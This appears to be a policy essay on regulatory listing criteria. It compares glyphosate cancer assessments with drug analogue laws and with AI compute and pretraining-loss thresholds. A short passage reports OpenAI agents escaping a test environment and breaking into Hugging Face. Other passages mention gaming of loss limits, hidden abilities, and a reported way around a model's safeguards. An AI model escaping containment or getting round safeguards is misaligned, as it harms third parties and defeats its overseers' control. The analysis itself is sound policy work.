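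The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of the World Health Organization, concluded in March 2015 that glyphosate probably causes cancer in people, after 17 experts from 11 countries had reviewed the evidence (IARC 2015). Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority reached almost the opposite conclusion. All but one of the experts from EU member states thought that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that glyphosate causes cancer (EFSA 2015).

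| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Substance assessed | Glyphosate, and weedkillers that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Studies used | Publicly available studies only | Published studies and companies' unpublished ones |
| Rats | Significant increases in cancer in two studies | No significant increase in any of nine studies |
| Mice | Cancer rose with dose in two studies | The same trends were not significant |
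| Tumours at high doses | Can be important evidence, especially if the tumour is rare | Unreliable, because general poisoning could explain them |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence | Unlikely |

EFSA attributed the disagreement mainly to the difference in the first row. It thought the other ingredients in weedkillers probably caused the DNA damage seen in some studies. IARC answered that it had also found strong evidence of DNA damage, and sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, for pure glyphosate. So that difference can explain only part of the disagreement. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal studies differently.

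Who gains may depend more on which studies assessors count than on how precise the criteria are. IARC uses only public data so that outsiders can check its work, and this policy excludes many studies that manufacturers paid for. EFSA can examine the raw data in those studies, but outsiders often can't. There are honest reasons for either policy, but counting the studies favors manufacturers over their critics, and excluding them does the reverse.

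Assessors with no stake in the result also disagree about ordinary studies, so the disagreement alone is not evidence of capture. The evidence of company influence comes from court documents. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which an employee of Monsanto, which developed Roundup, suggested writing a new paper that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

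The journal retracted the review in November 2025, after other scientists had cited it 614 times. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), the editor's main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being named as authors. He also criticised its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed. The retraction notice also raised the possibility of undisclosed payments, as the food policy writer Marion Nestle (2026) notes. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the paper's acknowledgments had properly described Monsanto's role.

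Sixty-six researchers want the journal to reverse its decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the notice identified no scientific error and that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors. They also argue that later reviewers who had all the data reached similar conclusions. Their first point is fair, because a ghostwritten paper can be correct. The third is weaker than it looks. One of the later reviews, by Helmut Greim and others, is one of two further papers that a publisher is investigating over ghostwriting claims, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Greim is also one of the 66, ten of whom disclosed work connected with glyphosate or with companies or others that have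 an interest in it. (There are interests on the other side as well. One of the researchers who asked for the new retractions has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.)

EFSA (2017) said that the alleged ghostwriting would have made no difference to regulators' decisions in Europe, even if the allegations were true. Its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and their raw data, and the two suspect reviews they had considered were among about 700 references on toxicity in mammals. The first reason is convincing, since a review has little influence on someone who can check the studies behind it. The number of references is less convincing, because one influential paper can outweigh many others.

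The American case looks worse. Mother Jones' *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) describes a memo showing that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the second of those reviews, published in 2013, and kept relying on it. David Kirkland, who co-wrote the review, denies that anyone ghostwrote it. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports a spokesman's statement that the EPA's new assessment will not use the retracted paper from 2000.

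Companies could also influence how assessors treat a study that goes against them. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a campaign group, alleges that EFSA dismissed one such study partly because of a possible viral infection. That argument reportedly came from an EPA official with close ties to Monsanto. Even if it did, it could still be right, so a review body would have to examine the argument as well as the person who made it.

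Pressure can come from governments too. In September 2026, Gillam reported in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (2026) that US officials were widening their review of glyphosate. Two months later, researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity welcomed the analyses in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), but Health Nerd objected in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) that they contained no new data. He also pointed out that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had long argued that glyphosate was dangerous and had put a lot of money into research on it. In December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

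Monsanto's emails are good evidence that the company tried to publish its own writing in the scientific literature under other people's names, but they don't show that glyphosate causes cancer or that EFSA would otherwise have reached a different conclusion.

A simple rule like the Delaney clause would not have avoided the dispute either, because assessors would still have had to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer in animals, which is what IARC and EFSA disagree about. A more precise rule could specify the statistical test, the highest dose that counts and whether unpublished studies qualify. Assessors would then have much less discretion, but companies would have good reason to lobby over those details when lawmakers wrote the rule.

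### The threshold in California's SB 1047

Lobbying over a rule can be very profitable because one change affects every item the rule covers, as the higher cutoffs did in Strempel's screening. But disputes over a cutoff tend to be public, and interested parties know when to take part. When a company disputes one study in a case-by-case review, by contrast, it may be the only outsider paying attention.

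California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, led to a dispute of this kind. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some modified versions of those models. A state agency would have updated the threshold from January 2027.

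An earlier draft also covered models trained with less compute, if developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have kept up with better training methods, but developers would have had to predict how their models would score on benchmarks. Dropping it made the law more predictable and helped any company that could get the same performance from less compute.

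The choice of metric also affected who would gain. In one version of the bill, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the $100 million figure was fixed but a state body could adjust the compute figure. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first, and that the price of computing then halves. A developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations without reaching $100 million, so the effective compute cutoff would have doubled without a vote. Companies training models just above the old limit would gain, even if their models were no safer.

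Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the threshold was one of his main objections. He thought it was both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also complained that the bill would apply strict requirements to even basic functions if a large system performed them (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Mowshowitz agreed that the threshold was the key question, but thought the most capable future models were the right target because they could make catastrophic harm possible (*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*).

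The changes between drafts show that choosing a metric also means choosing which companies to regulate, but they don't show regulatory capture. Technology companies' opposition to the bill doesn't mean that any of them obtained the $100 million figure or got the earlier wording removed. Newsom's objections could also be sincere, since training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger.

The alternative he raised, evaluating a system's actual risks regardless of its size, would also have helped some companies and hurt others. A large developer might have escaped regulation until officials judged its model dangerous, and it could have afforded experts to contest their evidence. A small company would have lost the certainty of being exempt.

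## How cutoffs are avoided and go out of date

A company can avoid a cutoff by changing its product so that the cutoff no longer applies. A cutoff can also stop working when nobody is trying to avoid it, because the link between the proxy it measures and the hazard weakens over time. Regulators can't always distinguish the two failures from the measurement alone. If SB 1047 had become law, for example, a developer might have trained a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations to stay outside the law, or because better methods made a larger training run a waste of money.

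Broader wording helps prevent people from avoiding a cutoff, because it covers substitutes as well as what was originally listed. It helps much less when a cutoff goes out of date, because someone still has to keep correcting the number or find a proxy that stays accurate for longer.

### When a redesign pays

Regulators often want manufacturers to redesign products in response to a cutoff. If a manufacturer changes a pesticide so that it breaks down in three weeks instead of three months, and nothing else about it gets worse, the persistence cutoff has worked as intended. Redesign is a problem when it changes the proxy used for the cutoff without reducing the hazard.

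Suppose that a listing would cost a producer L, that a redesign costs r, and that the new product has a chance q of ending up on the list anyway. Redesigning is worthwhile if

r < (1 − q)L

Under a pure cutoff, a product redesigned to fall below the number has almost no chance of being listed. A producer that would lose $10 million from a listing would therefore be willing to spend $1 million on the redesign. If a committee could examine the new product and had a 95% chance of listing it, the redesign would save an expected $0.5 million, less than its cost.

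A slow committee deters producers much less. If a review takes three years and the product earns most of its profit in those years, the producer has little reason to care that q is 95%. An open criterion protects against avoidance only if the committee works about as fast as the producers do.

The Stockholm Convention has listed compounds from one fluorine family four times. It listed PFOS in 2009 and PFHxS in 2022, and it has also listed PFOA and PFOA's long-chain relatives. Manufacturers had used some of the others long before 2009, so not all of them were substitutes for PFOS. But for years after the PFOS listing, a producer who gave up PFOS could still switch to a close relative.

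### New drugs and the laws that followed them

The best record of avoidance comes from drug law, where sellers adapt quickly and governments have tried several kinds of wording. Under the UN's 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances and most national drug laws, states list drugs molecule by molecule. A police laboratory can then tell definitely whether a drug is listed, but a slightly different molecule stays legal until somebody lists it.

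Germany banned the active ingredients of Spice, a smoking mixture that imitates cannabis, in January 2009. Lindigkeit and colleagues, in *Spice: A Never Ending Story?* (2009), reported that new products containing a closely related substitute flooded the market within four weeks. They thought the manufacturers probably had replacements ready before the ban. The European Union's drugs agency recorded about 100 new substances in 2014, and by the end of 2023 it was monitoring more than 950. Some of these would have appeared anyway, since sellers also look for novelty and cheap ingredients, but the German timing is hard to explain without the ban.

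Substitutes can also be more dangerous than the drugs they replace, because nobody has experience with them. In 1982 a badly made substitute for a listed opioid left several drug users in California with permanent symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease.

Congress responded to such drugs in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act. It treats an unlisted drug as a listed one if the seller intends it for human consumption and its chemical structure and, as most courts read the act, its effects are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug. Substantial similarity is a standard, and chemists have no agreed way to measure it. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado threw out analogue charges because the defendants had no fair warning, given that experts disagreed about whether the structures were similar enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court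 required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew either that the drug was controlled or what features made it an analogue.

Precedent hasn't helped much either. Juries decide similarity as a question of fact, so a conviction doesn't settle the question for the next trial, and prosecutors may have to pay for experts again. The Drug Enforcement Administration has continued to list analogues one at a time, which suggests that it finds the general test insufficient. The act lowers the expected gain from redesigning a drug, but nobody can predict well by how much, including the people it is supposed to deter.

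The United Kingdom went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016. The act bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. A chemist can't escape the ban by changing a molecule, because it also covers any substitute that works as a drug.

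The Home Office's review of the act (2018) found that it had largely ended open sale and that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. In the national crime survey, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used such drugs in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2% between 2015/16 and 2016/17. But sales had moved partly to street dealers, and use persisted among homeless people and prisoners, whom a household survey doesn't reach. Deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The act seems to have been better at bringing substitutes under the law than at reducing the harm they cause to health.

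It also bans drugs without considering whether they do any harm, so it has almost no gaps but many false listings. Even this wording left room for argument. The government's advisers concluded that "poppers" act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly, which would put them outside the ban. In 2017, some prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed in disputes about whether the exemption for medicines covered it, before the Court of Appeal ruled against the sellers.

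The United States has tried a rule that covers a whole class of fentanyl relatives. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily listed every compound whose structure differs from fentanyl's only in specified ways, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made the listing permanent in July 2025. A laboratory can check a molecule against the definition without deciding what "substantially similar" means, but the definition also covers thousands of molecules that nobody has made.

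The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) that law enforcement encounters with these substances fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The fall can't be credited to the American rule alone, because China, where many of the chemicals came from, adopted its own class-wide ban in May 2019. Ordinary fentanyl was already illegal and remained easy to get. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022. Some sellers moved to nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the definition doesn't cover. When federal scientists tested a few dozen of the fentanyl relatives, they found some with little or no opioid activity and at least one that blocks opioids, as an overdose antidote does.

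A class rule therefore works well when the whole class shares the hazard and the nearest substitute outside it is hard to make or sell. Fentanyl only partly meets those conditions. In AI, nobody has a comparable way to describe a family of dangerous models by structure, which is one reason lawmakers have turned to training compute.

### Governance misspecification

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, calls both avoidance and drift "governance misspecification". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024) describes laws that rely on a proxy term or metric to serve some background purpose. When the proxy stops working as intended, because of careless drafting or a change in technology, the law becomes ineffective or even counterproductive. LawAI borrowed "misspecification" from AI research, where a system that learns to maximise a badly chosen score can get a high score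 without doing the task.

The idea is useful because it directs attention to the rule's purpose. A drug seller who complies with a list of molecules breaks no law, but the drug may still kill someone. However, the term can make the problem sound more like a drafting mistake than it is. The German list in 2009 was probably as good as a list of known molecules could be, since even skilled drafters could not have named a compound they had never heard of.

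A cutoff can miss a dangerous incident even when it isn't based on a measured quantity such as compute, as a recent example from California shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025. The law was meant to alert the state to dangerous incidents, but it did not require a report of this one. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and an older bill, SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. It is hard to say whether that bill would have aged better, because its drafters had not seen such an incident either.

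### The compute lines now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can also designate models below that cutoff. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

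American states have since filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It took effect in 2026, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 cutoff. Illinois has enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that California's early decisions about which companies to cover will shape the system for years.

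The same number can cover different things, depending on which operations count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from LawAI, points out that researchers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. The EU counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Whatever a law leaves out of the count, developers have a reason to do more of. (They may have commercial reasons for doing it anyway.)

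SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals for larger changes, namely mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The cap would need its own criterion. If that criterion used the announcement's phrase "without human input", developers could avoid the cap by keeping a person nominally in charge, unless officials judged how much that person really did.

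### How fast a compute line drifts

Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 / 6^2) in two years. The LawAI article cites older research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. That is a gain of about two and a half times a year, so the compute needed would fall much more slowly.

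| Time since lawmakers set the line | Compute needed if efficiency doubles every nine months | Compute needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Training a model with the capability would take less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after two and a half years on the older estimate, or after about 15 months on the newer one.

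These are averages across many abilities, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability might fall faster or slower. They also assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. Still, there is now fairly direct evidence that the 10^26 cutoff has gone out of date. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

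Under SB 53, one model above the cutoff is enough to make its developer a frontier developer, which brings some duties. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a model applies only to models above the cutoff, so it seems not to cover most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less willing developer using the same methods would not have to.

Kaplan's disclosure suggests that estimates of efficiency could be too low, since outside researchers work from public guesses about how much compute each model used. If a model they thought had taken 3 × 10^26 operations really took 10^26, developers were three times more efficient than the researchers realised. The disclosure doesn't confirm the sixfold rate, because "less than 10^26" is only an upper limit.

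backslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more. He also offered a calculation. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and this year's new methods are worth a factor of three, then a model of that level still takes 10^26. He is guessing at both figures, but the point is sound. What matters for a line is how much compute the dangerous capability takes, and one developer's average model doesn't settle that.

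The most capable models also keep improving. METR found in a November 2026 analysis that the time horizons of AI models were doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued for two years, they would grow roughly a hundredfold (24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings). Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. More compute, better algorithms and better reinforcement learning all contribute to this trend, so it alone doesn't measure how out of date a compute cutoff becomes. But it shows how different the models on either side of an unchanged cutoff could be from those lawmakers had in mind.

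Lowering the cutoff to follow the capability would make the criterion over-inclusive instead of under-inclusive. At SB 1047's price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations would cost $2.8 million, even before computing gets cheaper. A cutoff there would cover many companies and some universities, most of them training models with no dangerous capability. Frequent revision would also use up the savings that made a cutoff attractive in Kaplow's comparison.

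### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are usually defended as a first step in assessing models, and that defence doesn't depend on their accuracy. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as an initial filter to identify models worth a closer look, then evaluating those models to determine what precautions they need. The LawAI article likewise calls a threshold a "trigger for further scrutiny" that needs a way to be updated.

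The case for using compute as a filter is mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a finished model can only be tested afterwards, and an inspector can later check the figure. Large runs need specialised chips and a lot of money, so a high cutoff exempts small companies and academic researchers. Compute also tracks performance, although individual abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. If dangerous abilities can arrive like that, it makes some sense to examine every model above a certain size, including those with no known problem.

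Critics thought the proxy too weak even for this. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models had repeatedly outperformed older ones many times their size, and developers could improve a model after training with little extra compute. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to change as the field did. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), preferred to regulate companies, using a trigger such as total spending on AI research. Under that trigger, a company that spends billions would remain covered even if its latest model took little compute.

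Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the critics' case. A filter should let harmless models through and catch nearly all hazardous ones. A 10^26 cutoff that clears most of a leading developer's models no longer does this, at least for individual models. It can still identify the developer if the company trains at least one model above the cutoff, and SB 53's revenue test is a step towards what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The EU's cutoff of 10^25 works better for now, since a model can be well under 10^26 and still exceed it. On the sixfold estimate, that advantage will last about 15 months.

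A spending or revenue test would miss a small company that fine-tuned somebody else's powerful model, and it doesn't identify which of a large company's models are dangerous. Governments can use it to choose which companies to regulate, but a treaty that lists capabilities would need another criterion.

### Pretraining loss as a replacement

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers track pretraining loss, a number that might stay useful for longer. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction scores near zero. The loss is the average over all tokens.

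Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e raised to the power of the loss, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's data gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the perplexity is close to two. One possible milestone for moving past a limit is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The limit would be a number, but somebody would have to judge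 whether developers had reached the milestone.

A limit on loss is attractive because loss falls when training gets more efficient. If a new algorithm gives the same result with a sixth of the compute, a compute cutoff doesn't account for the change, but a limit on loss applies as before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thought loss was much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right metric.

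To support the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Anyone setting a limit in 2025 would have badly misjudged when developers would reach it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI considers the test set small.

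### Comparing developers

Two developers' losses per token aren't comparable if their models split text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. One splits the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.90 per token. The other splits it into 130 and scores 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. A limit of 0.70 would stop one company but not the other.

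This is probably the easiest objection to answer. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score, and several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily make a shared set of test text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's post, explains that each company currently measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. The shared text would also have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would score too well.

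### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss figure by changing how they organise training or format the test. And a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

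The first of these has the best evidence. oaoage reproduces figures that compare loss with a general capability index, where higher scores are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss. A hypothetical loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Judged by the index, the limit would have falsely listed GPT-4.5 and missed the hazard from o3.

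A regulator who tracked only models' loss would have seen very little change in the past few years, even as capabilities began improving faster. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

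Loss can also mislead about pretraining itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower loss, because extra confidence must come with enough extra accuracy. For example, a model that picks the right one of two options 80% of the time, always with 80% confidence, has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a loss of 0.69, because its confident errors are penalised heavily. A limit on low loss would restrict the less accurate model first. Large language models are rarely that badly calibrated after pretraining, so this may matter more when developers deliberately game the limit than when they measure loss honestly.

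Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expects that a developer could easily game a loss cutoff by worsening a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Larsen and colleagues agree that loss could be gamed, and would want auditors to read the training code and data and try to elicit any abilities the company had hidden. They also warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company might change its training objective for good reasons. Auditors would then need to judge the company's purpose, which would remove much of the simplicity of a numerical limit.

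Lorica, like Larsen and colleagues, also points out that a limit on finished models doesn't stop the research behind them. Developers could use a pause to find better training methods and then apply them all at once when the limit rose, or a thief who had never accepted the limit could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because it would delay new capabilities in the meantime and because nearly every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem. They think Pachocki's proposal is good, but not as good as others. That seems fair for loss as one part of a voluntary agreement, but as the only criterion for listing a dangerous model, loss would have the same main weakness as compute, at a different stage of training.

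Pachocki names four difficulties, including comparison across developers and progress outside pretraining. He also concedes that the number is remote from any practical test of what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low loss can go, though it can't reach zero because some text is unpredictable. The remoteness may be the most serious of these problems for a treaty. A bioconcentration factor of 5,000 describes something a chemical does in a fish, but a committee can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help somebody break into a bank. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

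### Measuring the research instead of the model

Other proposals would measure the work that goes into developing the next model, rather than use a number to describe an existing one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how companies allocate their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities, with an independent auditor checking compliance. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

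A cap on research compute should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold for a single training run, because the experiments that produce better algorithms also use compute. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. However, the cap is a percentage of a company's total compute, so a company that doubles its total can also double its research compute without exceeding the cap.

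It also makes avoidance possible again, since a company could describe capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would hold up against such relabeling. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. That would be about as hard to avoid as the British drug ban, but it would also count safety research, which is part of what a slowdown is supposed to make time for.

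## Which errors cost more when AI capabilities are listed

Westover and Sheffield would rather have a definition that includes too much than one that includes too little, which reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. Two governments could agree on how often a listing criterion goes wrong and still disagree about whether to use it, because they are worried about different mistakes.

Suppose a treaty listed capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, and controlled the models that had them. The treaty could go wrong in four ways.

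| Error | Who bears most of the cost | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed capability (hazardous but never listed) | Victims of attacks or accidents, often in other countries | A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights |
| False listing (listed but harmless) | Developers, their customers, and anyone who would have gained from the research or the defences | States can lift the control, but lost time and failed competitors may not come back |
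| Late listing (hazardous and listed after a delay) | The same victims until the listing, then users who have come to rely on the model | The listing stops further harm unless the weights are already public |
| Listing kept too long (no longer hazardous, or no longer worth controlling) | Users and new companies, since established ones have already paid to comply | As for a false listing, once states agree to remove it |

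### What can't be taken back

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Listing a capability after that could still stop companies from selling access to the model, but the copies would remain, so a late listing would have nearly the same effect as no listing.

The harm from a false listing can outlast the listing, even though the listing itself is formally easier to reverse. If a control keeps a tool for finding software flaws away from hospitals for a year, lifting it doesn't undo the attacks they suffered in that year. Competition may not recover either, because startups that have closed won't reopen when a conference reverses its decision. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warned that testing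 every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups and entrench the largest companies.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without human help. That would make a false listing less expensive for a small company that only has to file reports, but it wouldn't help much if the listing banned the product.

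Governments may keep a listing too long because nobody has a strong reason to reopen the question. If removal needs consensus, one state whose companies have already adapted to the controls could keep them in place. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early design choices can have lasting effects, and they want governments to be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value.

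### Eighteen days in June

The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 shows how quickly a state can impose a control and lift it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that June, and had given Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a small group that included cyberdefenders. Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic had deliberately made these safeguards broad, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

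On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way, so Anthropic could not have predicted the order from past cases.

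Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thin evidence. The government had reported, only orally, a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could do the same and that defenders did it every day. This is only Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere.

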